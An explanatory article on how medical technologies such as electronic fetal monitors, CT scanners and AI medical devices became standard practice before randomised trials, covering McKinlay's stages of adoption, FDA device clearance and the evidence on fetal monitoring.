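# How professions came to rely on new technology before it was tested, from fetal monitors to AI scribes

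## How a new tool becomes standard practice before it is tested

Doctors, hospitals and lawyers regularly adopt new technology, such as monitors, scanners, surgical techniques and programs that draft text. Medicine can test such tools in clinical trials, and courts expect lawyers to verify what they file, but quite often the check has come years after the tool became routine. This happened with the fetal heart monitors of the 1970s, and something similar is happening with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note.

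Professionals trained in scepticism still come to rely on untested tools, partly because they seldom decide alone. Default trust means relying on a tool without having tested it or seen an independent test, because nothing has given cause for doubt. Most people treat a lift or a thermometer this way. Institutional deference is the same habit in an organisation. A hospital, for example, accepts a tool on the word of the maker, a regulator, a respected peer or a payer (an insurer or government programme that covers the bill) and runs no check of its own. Sellers encourage this by offering vendor assurance, a statement that the product is safe or accurate, in place of independent evidence.

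A new machine can go untested even when everyone involved behaves reasonably. A doctor may assume that the hospital checked it, the hospital may assume that the regulator did, and the regulator may only have compared it with an older machine.

### What it means to say that a tool works

People who say that a tool works may mean that it performs well under ideal conditions in the laboratory, that it gives accurate results in ordinary use, with tired staff and unselected patients, or that it helps people live longer or suffer less. A tool can do the first two without the third. For example, a scanner can produce an excellent image of a tumour, and radiologists in a busy hospital can read it correctly, but the patient may still do no better because the finding does not change the treatment.

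The Office of Technology Assessment's *Assessing the Efficacy and Safety of Medical Technologies* (1978), a report for the US Congress, sets out five questions about a diagnostic device: does it perform reliably, does it permit accurate diagnoses, does it replace other diagnostic procedures, do its results affect treatment, and does the patient's health improve? The report also distinguishes efficacy, the probability of benefit under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, the probability of benefit under average conditions.

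Accuracy has several measures, and a tool can do well on one and poorly on another. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people, of whom 10 are ill, it flags 9 of the 10 but also 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only 9 of its 108 alarms (about 8%) are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 were ill, 90% of its alarms would be correct. Doctors were slow to notice the false alarms from the Wassermann test for syphilis. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they used it for over 40 years before anyone discovered that only half the patients with positive results had the disease.

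Developers of models that produce a risk score often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC does not depend on the score at which the alarm goes off, it is convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to how many false alarms a ward will get.

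Validation means testing whether a tool does what its maker claims. Makers usually start with their own data, on which the tool tends to look better than it is because they have adjusted it to fit similar cases. External validation uses data the maker did not use, and local validation uses the adopter's own cases. Local validation matters because patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* draws on a national survey that asked hospitals whether they had used their own data to check predictive AI for accuracy and for bias, and whether they had monitored it after installation.

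A tool can pass all of this and still fail to help patients. To find out whether it helps, researchers generally want a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to the new method or a comparison. Patients often recover on their own, or feel better simply because they have been treated, and doctors tend to choose patients they expect to do well. Chance assignment spreads these influences across both groups, so researchers can credit a remaining difference in outcome to the method. The same congressional office acknowledged the limits of trials in a 1976 appendix, *Development and Diffusion of Medical Technology*. Trials cost a lot and may run for years without a clear answer, and a fair test of an operation may require a risky sham operation. A trial may be unnecessary where doctors already know how a condition runs its course, and the office gave the cardiac pacemaker as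 an example.

### McKinlay's seven stages

In *From “Promising Report” to “Standard Procedure”* (1981), the sociologist John McKinlay described in seven stages how an untested practice usually becomes routine: the promising report, adoption by professionals and organisations, public acceptance and endorsement by the state or insurers, standard procedure with observational reports, the randomised trial, professional denunciation, and finally erosion and discreditation.

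The process begins with enthusiastic reports of success. In 1980, the *Boston Globe* described a doctor at Johns Hopkins University who treated inoperable liver cancer with radioactive antibodies and saw tumours shrink sharply in seven of eight patients. Newspapers print such stories because readers hope for cures, and medical journals add to the enthusiasm by publishing successes far more readily than failures. Colleagues also pass the news along. Someone may then try the method on 25 or even 100 patients, but McKinlay classed even a long series as just another promising report if it lacked a proper comparison.

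At this point a careful doctor often runs a small pilot study. The physician Thomas Chalmers thought these pilots might be the main reason for the shortage of decent trials. In a 1975 article that McKinlay quotes at length, he described a doctor who gives the new treatment to every patient in turn, to settle the dose and learn whom it suits. If the results look excellent, the doctor feels he cannot ethically withhold the treatment from a control group. If they look bad, he feels he cannot ethically give it to anyone else, though he may simply have picked patients who were too ill to benefit. If they look much like the results of existing treatment, he has little reason to spend his time proving it. In each case he runs no trial, and ten years may pass before other researchers do. Chalmers proposed randomising the first patients, before anyone has formed a view of the treatment.

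That remedy is complicated by the fact that a technology's effectiveness changes as equipment improves and doctors gain skill, as Jack Homer (1981) pointed out in *Effect of Government Regulation on the Emergence of a New Medical Technology*. His main example was balloon angioplasty, which opens narrowed coronary arteries with a balloon-tipped catheter. Doctors had introduced it in 1977, and by 1981 its makers had already changed the shapes and sizes of the catheters. A trial of the first patients would have measured the results of inexperienced doctors using early equipment. In one run of Homer's computer simulation, doctors abandon a technology after poor reports and return to it once they have learned which patients it helps. A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, but a trial that starts with the first patient may still need repeating once the tool has matured.

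McKinlay uses "adoption" to mean the moment when institutions commit money, time and reputation. Doctors feel pressure from their peers and want to be up to date and to help. He doubted that personal profit was the main motive for most of them. Desperation also plays a part. Chemotherapy for leukaemia spread almost as soon as it became available, before there was evidence that it worked. *Development and Diffusion of Medical Technology* treats this as a paradox, because each doctor with a desperately ill patient may be right to try whatever exists, but together they can bring a useless or dangerous treatment into wide use.

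Hospitals also buy new equipment because their medical staff ask for it and because it may improve their standing against competitors. One study that McKinlay cites found that expensive technologies spread faster as insurers and other third parties supplied more of a hospital's income. Large hospitals usually bought first and smaller ones followed.

He also looked at where doctors got their information, and much of it came from vendors. In one study of a new drug, about half of physicians first heard of it from detail men (the drug companies' sales representatives) and about another quarter from company mailings and periodicals. Professional journals were the final source before adoption for only a fifth. These figures show where doctors heard about the drug, not whether they believed what they heard. The promotional material was also often poor. A 1977 analysis of the promotion of Valium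 and Librium, two tranquillisers, found an advertisement with 177 references, 160 of them unrelated to the use it recommended. Yet McKinlay observed that drugs had the best quality control of any class of innovation.

Next, the public begins to demand the innovation. Professionals often say that they are responding to this demand, but McKinlay thought that they had largely created it. They then persuade the state or private insurers to pay, through lobbying and expert testimony or through community groups that apply pressure for them. Once the state has acted, he argued, the innovation is past the point of no return. One reason, judging by his later stages, is that payment supports equipment, buildings and training posts, and the people who depend on them have reason to defend the procedure. The cardiologist Eugene Braunwald, writing about coronary bypass surgery in 1977, saw an enterprise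 developing “a momentum and constituency of its own”. The state also funds research into whether it should pay only after it has agreed to do so.

Most of that research is observational, meaning it describes what happened to patients who had the procedure, without a randomly assigned comparison group. Chalmers counted 77 papers in 1970 on coronary artery surgery, covering more than 5,000 patients. Only two were controlled, and both had results unfavorable to the operation. For emergency surgery on bleeding ulcers, he found 61 uncontrolled studies that produced enthusiastic support and three controlled trials that failed to show the operation was better. McKinlay placed CT scanning and electronic fetal monitoring at this stage too. Even a large body of observational research can hide serious harm. Doctors had been prescribing clofibrate, a drug meant to prevent heart attacks by lowering cholesterol,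 for thirteen years when a World Health Organization trial found that regular users were 25% more likely to die of a broad range of disorders than people on a placebo.

By the time researchers propose a randomised trial, the procedure is already standard practice, and doctors object that withholding it would be unethical. McKinlay saw a double standard, since the same doctors consider it ethical to give every patient an untested procedure. Researchers make concessions to get a trial started. In a British trial that H. G. Mather and colleagues published in 1971, heart attack patients received care either at home or in a hospital coronary care unit. Objections from interested groups shaped the trial's design, and some of those groups later criticised the design they had forced on it.

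When a trial gives an unwelcome result, critics denounce it in letters to the journal and editorials by invited experts, and a committee may review the evidence and endorse the procedure. Some of the criticism is sound, but McKinlay complained that critics hold the trial to standards they never applied to the reports that had made the procedure popular. Sometimes doctors simply keep using the procedure. Between 1946 and 1955, researchers carried out 13 evaluations of stilbestrol, a synthetic hormone given to prevent miscarriage. Seven produced enthusiastic reports, but none of those was a controlled trial. The six with simultaneous control patients found no benefit. In the late 1960s, roughly 50,000 women a year were still taking it during pregnancy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not issue a directive against this use until 1971, after cancers had appeared in some daughters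 of women who had taken the drug.

Support for a procedure usually declines slowly, often over more than a decade. Doctors use it on a narrower range of patients or keep it as a last resort, and they generally drop it only when a replacement appears. In a few cases, a scandal ends its use sooner.

McKinlay called the sequence a heuristic device and warned that it suggests more order than really exists. He did not claim that every innovation passes through every stage in order. He wrote that the overwhelming majority of innovations end up discarded or discredited, but he gave no count. Most of his examples are failures, though CT scanning kept its place in medicine. His account is more convincing on why evidence arrives late than on what the evidence will show. He argued that governments should fund only services of demonstrated effectiveness, and that people who wanted an unproven operation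 could buy it themselves.

### Drugs from 1962, devices from 1976

A law can require that a new tool be tested before it comes into general use. The United States has had such a law for drugs since 1962 and a much looser one for devices since 1976.

Both grew out of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. While Congress was preparing that Act, a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide, made with a toxic solvent, killed about 100 people. Congress responded by requiring makers of a new drug to give FDA 60 days to look for safety problems before selling it, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). The rule did not cover devices. FDA could act against a device only after it was on sale, and then had to prove that it was dangerous or fraudulent.

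Then thalidomide, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. By FDA's account, both houses of Congress voted unanimously in October 1962 to make manufacturers prove that a drug works before they sell it, with evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. President Kennedy had also proposed a device bill that year. Peter Barton Hutt, FDA's chief counsel from 1971 to 1975, said at a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) that Congress put the device bill aside to deal with thalidomide. Congress said it would return to devices the following year, but it took fourteen years to do so.

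So the gap began as an accident of legislative timing. In 1970, a government committee under Theodore Cooper argued for treating devices differently because makers modify them continually and their risks vary enormously. In MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023), Hutt illustrates that range with tongue depressors and artificial hearts. Injuries made the issue urgent. By 1975, at least 16 deaths had been reported involving the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that sits in the womb, and Congress was also concerned about failing pacemakers. The Medical Device Amendments became law on 28 May 1976.

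The amendments sort devices into three classes by risk. Class III includes most life-sustaining and implanted devices, which generally need premarket approval based on evidence that the particular device is safe and effective. When expert panels first sorted the existing types of devices, they recommended only 4% for Class III, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Under section 510(k) of the Act, makers of most other devices only had to notify FDA 90 days before selling them.

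FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* describes the current standard for a 510(k), which is substantial equivalence. The maker names a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technological characteristics, the two are equivalent. If the characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Those data can come from engineering bench tests, and FDA asks for clinical data only where it thinks them necessary.

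Hutt told the Institute of Medicine workshop that he and his fellow drafters wrote 510(k) as a reporting requirement. Until 1990 a company simply sent in its notice and put the product on the market. The law that changed this also let companies use as predicates devices that had reached the market through 510(k) after 1976. A new device can therefore have a predicate from the 1990s, whose own predicate is a pre-1976 device that FDA never individually reviewed.

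For that reason the Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that clearance was not a determination that a device was safe or effective. Its committee did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and it took some confidence from the long clinical use of the older devices. But it also found the information on harm after sale too poor to be useful, so that confidence had little evidence behind it. Jeffrey Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends the clearance route as the right approach for most devices, and he puts its share of all devices that need premarket review at 98%. In *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, Michelle Tarver (2026), writing as head of FDA's device centre, credited the amendments' approach with helping to bring tens of thousands of devices to patients.

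Most AI medical devices have been cleared in the same way. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023, of which 668 came through 510(k). Only 368 had any reported details of a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials. The result of a later census, which runs to December 2025, is in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Many of these products may well be accurate, but a hospital can't take clearance as proof that they improve outcomes, because FDA usually did not assess that.

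### How much of medicine had been tested by 1978

Neither law covered procedures. A surgeon could perform a new operation without a licence from the FDA, and the profession judged its own methods. In 1978, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that controlled trials had shown only 10 to 20% of the procedures then in use to be efficacious. The figure was an estimate by Kerr White, a member of the office's health advisory committee, and was not based on a count. Some of the other 80 to 90% had failed a trial, but many had never been tested in one, and a few were so plainly beneficial that a trial would have added little.

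The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, supported 755 clinical trials in 1975. More than 300 tested cancer chemotherapy, and only 25 evaluated surgical procedures. McKinlay cites a similar imbalance in journal reports on cardiovascular treatment from 1971, where 9 of 16 studies of medical treatments had controls but none of the 49 studies of surgery did. Even in leading medical journals, two reviews found that nearly 75% of the research reports they analysed drew conclusions that were invalid or unsupportable on statistical grounds alone.

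The Office of Technology Assessment considered testing every technology an overwhelming task, so it wanted the government to set priorities. It also wanted useful technologies to reach patients quickly. Homer reported that some critics already blamed FDA's rigid reading of the 1962 law for a net loss to society, because it slowed good technologies along with bad ones. But the office could also point to lobotomy, which doctors adopted widely in the early 1950s and gave up after serious challenges to its safety and benefit. It named the CT scanner, mammography and the electronic fetal monitor as technologies that American medicine was using frequently in 1978 without adequate evidence of efficacy and safety.

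## Electronic fetal monitoring: routine use that trials did not reverse

An electronic fetal monitor records a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. Usually the mother wears a belt with an ultrasound sensor for the heartbeat and a pressure sensor for the contractions. Once her waters have broken, staff can replace the ultrasound sensor with an electrode clipped to the baby's scalp. The machine plots both signals on a continuous chart called the cardiotocograph (CTG), or trace.

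A baby's heart normally beats 110 to 160 times a minute at the end of pregnancy, and the rate varies with sleep, movement and contractions. Obstetricians hoped that a falling heart rate, especially after contractions, would show that a baby was short of oxygen, so that they could deliver it quickly, by caesarean or with forceps, before it died or suffered brain damage. Many doctors believed that lack of oxygen during birth caused most cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement. According to Sartwelle, Johnston and Arda (2015), the monitor's inventors predicted that it would halve cerebral palsy, intellectual disability and deaths in labour. Their paper, *Perpetuating Myths, Fables, and Fairy Tales*, is a polemic against the monitor, and its lead author works at a law firm.

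Before the monitor, a nurse, midwife or doctor listened to the baby's heartbeat at intervals through a stethoscope and felt the contractions by hand. Under current guidelines, staff should generally listen for a minute at least every 15 minutes in the first stage of labour and every 5 minutes in the second. These intervals are based on common sense, as Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues (2017) point out in *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, and seem to have started as clinical trial protocols. So nobody had properly tested the old method either, and no trial has compared the monitor with no monitoring.

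### From a home workshop to 85% of births

Edward Hon, one of the monitor's inventors, made a prototype of the scalp electrode in his home workshop and came to the delivery room at 3 a.m. to try it, according to Thacker's (1989) history of the monitor's spread, *The Impact of Technology Assessment and Medical Malpractice on the Diffusion*. Hewlett-Packard began selling a monitor in Europe in 1968 and brought it to the United States around 1970, according to *Fetal Monitoring*, an online history. By 1972 American hospitals had about 1,000 monitoring systems. In a 1976 survey, 278 of 279 hospital obstetric training programmes used them, and in another survey that year 77% of physicians thought the monitor should be used in every labour.

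Nationally, staff used electronic fetal monitoring in 47.7% of births in 1980. *ACOG Recommendations for Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (Coughlin and Huntzinger, 2005) gives the share as 62% in 1988, 74% in 1992 and 85% in 2002.

The early evidence came from hospitals' own results. Deaths around birth fell as monitoring increased, and some hospitals found that monitored babies did better than unmonitored babies from easier labours. But newborn care was improving in other ways during the same years, and none of these comparisons was randomised.

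Most obstetricians relied on the word of colleagues at leading university hospitals, some of whom had helped to develop the technology. Between 1971 and 1975 the National Institutes of Health gave almost $1 million in contracts to investigators at the University of Southern California, a major developer of the monitor. Corometrics, a manufacturer, also funded research there, and Thacker notes that the published papers did not acknowledge this funding. The National Institutes of Health did not pay for a randomised trial of the monitor. Another federal programme, which supplied maternity services and wanted to know whether they worked, funded the two early American trials.

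Nearly every training hospital already had fetal monitors when the 1976 device law passed, and by 1988 the FDA had taken no specific action on them. Thacker doubted that a review would have settled much, because he expected the agency to ask whether monitors recorded the heart rate reliably, which they did, and not whether monitoring helped babies.

### What the trials found

In 1976 Albert Haverkamp and colleagues in Denver published one of the first randomised trials of electronic fetal monitoring. It compared the monitor with listening to the fetal heartbeat at intervals in women with high-risk pregnancies, who should have been the most likely to benefit. Babies in the monitored group did no better, and more of the mothers had caesareans.

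One possible explanation for the extra caesareans was that doctors were acting on the trace without checking it with a blood test. A small blood sample from the baby's scalp shows whether the blood has become acidic, a sign of oxygen shortage. Haverkamp's team therefore ran a second trial, published in 1979, in which doctors could use this test. It randomised 690 high-risk women into three groups, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Fetal heart rate monitoring and cesarean delivery rate*. Caesareans again rose with monitoring. When Thacker pooled the trials that used scalp sampling, monitoring still increased caesareans, but by less than in the other trials.

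The largest trial, published in 1985, involved almost 13,000 women in Dublin. All had one-to-one care throughout labour, and about a quarter received oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. Monitoring did not reduce deaths or cerebral palsy, but fewer monitored babies had seizures. Seizures in a newborn can be a sign of brain injury, so this was the first solid evidence that the monitor might protect babies. The investigators found the benefit only in labours that were long or involved oxytocin, and suggested that selective monitoring might be better than monitoring everyone. When they followed up the 39 surviving babies who had had seizures, those from the monitored group were doing no better at one year old than the others.

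Alfirevic and colleagues pooled all 13 trials they found, with more than 37,000 women, for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Twelve of the trials compared continuous monitoring with listening at intervals. With continuous monitoring, caesareans rose from about 36 to 59 per 1,000 women, and deliveries with forceps or suction from 102 to 118. Seizures halved, from about 3 per 1,000 babies. About 3 babies per 1,000 died in either group. Cerebral palsy was somewhat more common with monitoring, but only two trials had measured it and the difference could easily be chance.

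According to *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* (Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), if 667 women have continuous monitoring, one baby avoids a seizure and 15 more women have a caesarean.

The reviewers rated only two of the 13 trials as high quality, and most date from before 1994, when doctors performed far fewer caesareans. Staff also knew which women were on the monitor. The reviewers had moderate confidence in the result for seizures and low confidence in the results for caesareans, deaths and cerebral palsy.

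The trials suggest that monitoring accounts for a minority of today's caesareans. About 32% of American babies are now born by caesarean, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *C-section rates in US remain high as experts weigh risks and benefits* (2026). If the pooled increase of 63% applied to the 85% of births with a monitor, monitoring would account for roughly a third of those operations. The true share is probably smaller, because doctors schedule many caesareans before labour begins.

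### Why nearly every alarm is false

In 1996 Karin Nelson and colleagues studied how well the trace predicts cerebral palsy. They looked at two patterns that worry obstetricians: repeated late drops in the heart rate and a loss of its normal variation. Only one in 500 babies whose trace showed either pattern had cerebral palsy, a positive predictive value of 0.2%.

Fetal monitors give mostly false alarms for cerebral palsy mainly because the condition is rare, and this would be true even of a monitor that caught every case. If 10 babies in 10,000 will develop cerebral palsy, and the monitor flags all of them along with a tenth of the healthy babies, it gives 10 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The share of false alarms would fall substantially only if the monitor flagged far fewer healthy babies.

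The trace is also difficult to read. Clinicians often disagree about how to interpret the same trace, and the same clinician may read it differently on another day.

Some of these alarms may only look false. If a baby was short of oxygen and a quick caesarean saved it, the baby would grow up healthy and the alarm would be counted as a mistake. *Long-term neurological health of the term offspring born via cesarean section*, a study from January 2026, found no link between emergency caesareans for a worrying trace and later neurological illness. That result would be expected if the operations had rescued the babies, but also if the babies had never been in danger. Randomised trials can separate these explanations, because successful rescues should leave the monitored group with less cerebral palsy. The two trials that measured cerebral palsy found no such reduction, though they were too small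 to rule one out.

### How the profession took the criticism

David Banta and Stephen Thacker published the first systematic review of the evidence in 1979. They reviewed about 600 books and articles but relied mainly on the four randomised trials then available. They concluded that there was too little evidence to support routine monitoring and that monitoring clearly raised the caesarean rate. Banta and Thacker (2001), in *Historical controversy in health technology assessment*, describe clinicians' response, in public and in the journals, as “harsh ad hominem criticism”. That is the reviewers' own account, but Kruse (1982), in *Electronic fetal monitoring during labor*, also wrote that the review had intensified the debate. He wrote that most early studies clearly showed better results in high-risk labours, but acknowledged that only five studies had been controlled.

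The British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane, after whom the review organisation is named, was harsher. In 1979 he ranked the medical specialties by their use of randomised trials. Chest physicians who treated tuberculosis came first, and obstetrics and gynaecology got the wooden spoon for coming last. He suggested that the initials G and O could stand for “GO ahead without evaluation!” Cochrane wrote, in a passage McKinlay quotes at length, that obstetricians had brought nearly all births into hospital without a trial and had then added a series of expensive innovations, including induction, ultrasound and fetal monitoring, without rigorous evaluation.

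Official opinion shifted, but use of the monitor kept rising. A panel of the National Institutes of Health concluded in 1979 that listening at intervals was acceptable in all pregnancies, though it wanted doctors to strongly consider the monitor in high-risk ones. By 1987 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) accepted listening as an alternative in routine labour. Neither body asked anyone to stop using the monitor. The trials and then the denunciation came in the order McKinlay described, after the procedure had become standard, but the final decline never followed.

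### Lawsuits, staffing and training

Doctors often blame lawyers for the continued routine use of electronic fetal monitoring. In Caesar's *The 'worst test in medicine'?* (2025), the obstetrician Jennifer Lincoln says that obstetricians face many lawsuits and that "lawyers live and breathe on fetal monitoring, so we're stuck with it".

Electronic monitoring gave lawyers a new kind of evidence. When staff listened at intervals, the only record was their notes, and a lawyer could do little with a note that the heart had sounded normal. A trace covers the whole labour, so years later an expert witness who knows that the child is disabled can point to the minute when the doctor should have operated. Sartwelle and colleagues argue that this made cerebral palsy lawsuits more common and more expensive, and that doctors responded by operating whenever a trace looked doubtful.

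Fetal monitors can produce evidence against doctors, but Alfirevic and colleagues cite a synthesis of 11 studies in which maternity staff saw the monitor's trace as proof of the baby's condition and as protection against criticism and litigation. Courts generally judge negligence by the standard of care, meaning what a competent professional is expected to do. Once most obstetricians used the monitor, a doctor who did without it risked having to explain why.

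Thacker thought that this fear rested on a misreading of the law. Courts usually accept a method that a reputable minority of doctors favours, so listening at intervals should have been defensible. A doctor who used the monitor might even be liable for complications if it led to a caesarean that listening would not have. But he conceded that when a child has a serious disability, people find it hard not to compensate the family, whatever the scientific evidence. Most claims also ended in settlements, so courts had few chances to confirm his reading.

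Nobody had measured how much liability contributed to the use of fetal monitors. In a 1987 survey of about 2,000 ACOG members, monitoring featured in 46% of obstetric claims, more than any other characteristic. But staff were already monitoring about half of all births in 1980, so the figure may simply reflect how common monitoring was. Thacker thought lawsuits did little to spread the monitor but might do more to keep it in use.

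The monitor also reduces nurses' work. Without it, a nurse who follows the guidelines has to be at the bedside every five minutes while the mother is pushing, and must keep notes. The monitor records automatically, and hospital systems can show the traces on screens at a central desk, so one nurse can watch several women at once. In WHYY's *Investigating the high rates of C-sections*, the *New York Times* reporter Sarah Kliff, whose November 2025 article called monitoring the worst test in medicine, gives business, efficiency and lawsuits as reasons hospitals keep it. Insurers' willingness to pay for monitoring had also helped.

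Over time, listening at intervals became harder to go back to. Thacker reported that newly qualified obstetricians felt uncomfortable with it because they had hardly done it during training. *Why Are We Using Electronic Fetal Monitoring?*, an article for family doctors, makes the same point about nurses and says that hospitals would need to offer more training before staff could go back. A hospital that wanted to follow the trials would therefore have to retrain its staff and probably hire more, and its lawyers might object to the change.

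In Britain, national guidance recommends offering women at low risk of complications listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals rather than continuous monitoring. Even so, about 60% of women in labour there meet the official criteria for continuous monitoring, according to *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*.

### The case for the monitor, and the INFANT trial

Defenders of the monitor point out that it halves seizures and that the trials were too small to show whether it also prevents deaths. The pooled result is compatible with anything from 41% fewer deaths to 23% more. If monitoring cut deaths by 14%, the review's best estimate, a trial would need roughly 250,000 women in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Some earlier analyses counted only deaths that doctors attributed to lack of oxygen in labour, and one found 58% lower odds of such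 deaths with monitoring. That estimate was uncertain, with a range from 2% to 83% lower, and it depended on judgments about the cause of each death.

Critics reply that defenders can't dismiss the trials as too small and then cite them as evidence that monitoring prevents seizures. *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor*, a rebuttal of recent defenders, adds that nobody has shown that preventing these seizures helps children in the long run. The first objection is weak, since a trial can be large enough to detect one effect and too small to detect another. The second is stronger, and researchers could still settle it. As Alfirevic and colleagues point out, the babies in the trials are now adults, and researchers could follow them up while the medical records still exist.

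Defenders of monitoring also hoped to improve how traces were interpreted. If tired or inexperienced staff misread traces, software that read them consistently might save babies and prevent needless operations. The INFANT trial tested this in 24 maternity units in Britain and Ireland between 2010 and 2013. All the women had continuous monitoring. For half of them, chosen at random, software also analysed the trace and displayed a blue, yellow or red alert depending on how serious the pattern looked, but it gave no advice on what to do next.

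Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017) reported the results in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*. They analysed 46,042 women. In the software group, 172 babies had a poor outcome, such as death or brain injury, compared with 171 in the other group. Caesarean rates and the children's development at age two did not differ meaningfully either.

An expert panel then reviewed the care of 71 babies who had a bad outcome and acidic blood at birth. It judged that better care might have changed the outcome for 14 of 35 in the software group and 13 of 36 in the other group. There was room for improvement, but the alerts did not improve care. Staff may have recognised the problem and responded badly, or the alerts may have come too late or among too many others.

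*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* objects that the same staff cared for both groups, and suggests that they may have applied what they learned from the software to everyone, which would hide a benefit. A second objection is that the software looked for the same features as a human reader. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* applies this to all three randomised trials of such programs, none of which found improved outcomes, and argues that software has to find something people cannot see. That may be right, but accepting it means giving up the original hope that reading the usual patterns more carefully would be enough.

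### Guidelines and AI readers in 2025 and 2026

ACOG's October 2025 guideline, *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, covers how to interpret the trace and respond to it. The obstetrician Hector Chapa's summary, *New Intrapartum FHT Guidance* (2025), describes monitoring as fully integrated into care despite its limited ability to prevent deaths and lasting neurological harm. The guideline also calls for more standardised interpretation, noting that doctors more often cite a worrying trace as the reason for unplanned caesareans in Black and Hispanic women. PeriGen, which sells trace-reading software, includes that passage in *Discussion Topics in Response to ACOG Clinical Practice Guideline (Number 10)*, a page explaining how its products fit the guidance. Standardised reading is a reasonable aim, but the INFANT trial is a reason to ask for outcome data before buying software to achieve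 it.

By contrast, *Fetal Heart Rate Auscultation, 4th Edition*, from the American association of obstetric nurses (AWHONN), describes listening to the fetal heart at intervals as an evidence-based method for low-risk pregnancies. It also covers the staffing and legal questions a hospital would face in bringing the method back.

Others want a better monitor. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of fetal heart rate monitoring*, Frasch, Evans and Steer (2026) agree that the present monitor leads to unnecessary caesareans, but they blame outdated ways of reading its patterns. Steer was one of the INFANT investigators. The three want AI to track tiny beat-to-beat changes in the heart rate and doctors to combine the trace with facts about the mother, such as her age and weight. They say this can detect trouble early enough to fix it by changing the mother's position or medication, but they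 cite no trial in which it did.

The US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, began a four-year, $90.7 million programme in 2026 to develop new fetal monitoring signals. One team will receive up to $39.3 million for a wearable device that estimates the baby's oxygen level, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Penn researchers join ARPA-H initiative to develop next-gen fetal monitoring device*. Estimating oxygen addresses false alarms more directly than another reading of the heart rate would, because obstetricians originally wanted to know about the baby's oxygen. The agency plans to start testing in June 2027 how to combine the new signals into a single result, according to Health Data Management's *ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027* (2026). Kate Arnold, the obstetrician who runs the programme, presented no patient outcomes when she described it in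 November 2026.

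## CT scanners and pulse oximeters: early adoption that proved largely right

Fetal monitors became routine before anyone had shown that they helped, and the trials that followed were mostly disappointing. Hospitals took up the CT scanner in the 1970s and the pulse oximeter in the 1980s in much the same way, and few doctors would now give up either. But the scanner's radiation and the oximeter's tendency to read too high in patients with dark skin both received too little attention for decades.

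### How CT scanners spread

On an ordinary X-ray film the body's structures overlap, so the skull hides much of the brain. Computed tomography (CT) avoids this by moving an X-ray source and detector around the patient. Early machines took between 30,000 and 300,000 readings per scan, and a computer turned them into an image of a thin slice of the body. The image could show differences in density a tenth the size of those visible on film.

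Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British electronics company EMI, began working on the CT scanner in 1967. EMI was at first unwilling to bear the financial risk, and the British government paid for four prototypes, according to *What Is Medical Technology and Why Should It Be Assessed?*, part of a 1976 report for Congress. The company expected to sell about 25 machines worldwide, according to *NEJM*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie that summarizes a history of CT.

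The Mayo Clinic installed the first commercial CT scanner in the United States in June 1973. The country had 45 by the end of 1974, 475 by the end of 1976 and 1,471 by May 1980, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1981). In 1977 buyers were installing about 40 a month. Intensive care units, another expensive technology, had never spread faster than 20 a month.

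Radiologists thought the images were so plainly better that a reasonable doctor could readily accept the scanner. The scanner was also profitable. A typical EMI head scanner cost $410,000 in 1976, and estimates of yearly profit from running a scanner ranged from $51,000 to $291,000. Federal health programmes paid for scans with almost no limit, and *Summary and Conclusions*, the last chapter of the 1981 report, considers this the real boost to the scanner's spread.

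GAO's *Computed Tomography Scanners* (1978) records that some states tried to slow the buying by halting purchases. But the planning laws did not cover machines that doctors bought for their own offices, and many hospitals may have ordered scanners in 1975 to get ahead of the rules. The largest hospitals bought first. Even so, McKinlay reports that when David Banta studied the pattern in 1980, several big public hospitals that mainly served poor patients, including Bellevue in New York and Cook County in Chicago, still had no scanner.

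### What was still unknown in 1978

Banta, who later reviewed the fetal monitor with Stephen Thacker, directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study of CT for Congress until December 1977. The resulting report, *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1978), found that nobody had completed well-designed studies of the scanner's efficacy before it came into wide use. The National Institutes of Health had started a trial in 1973, but hospitals bought scanners while the researchers were still collecting data.

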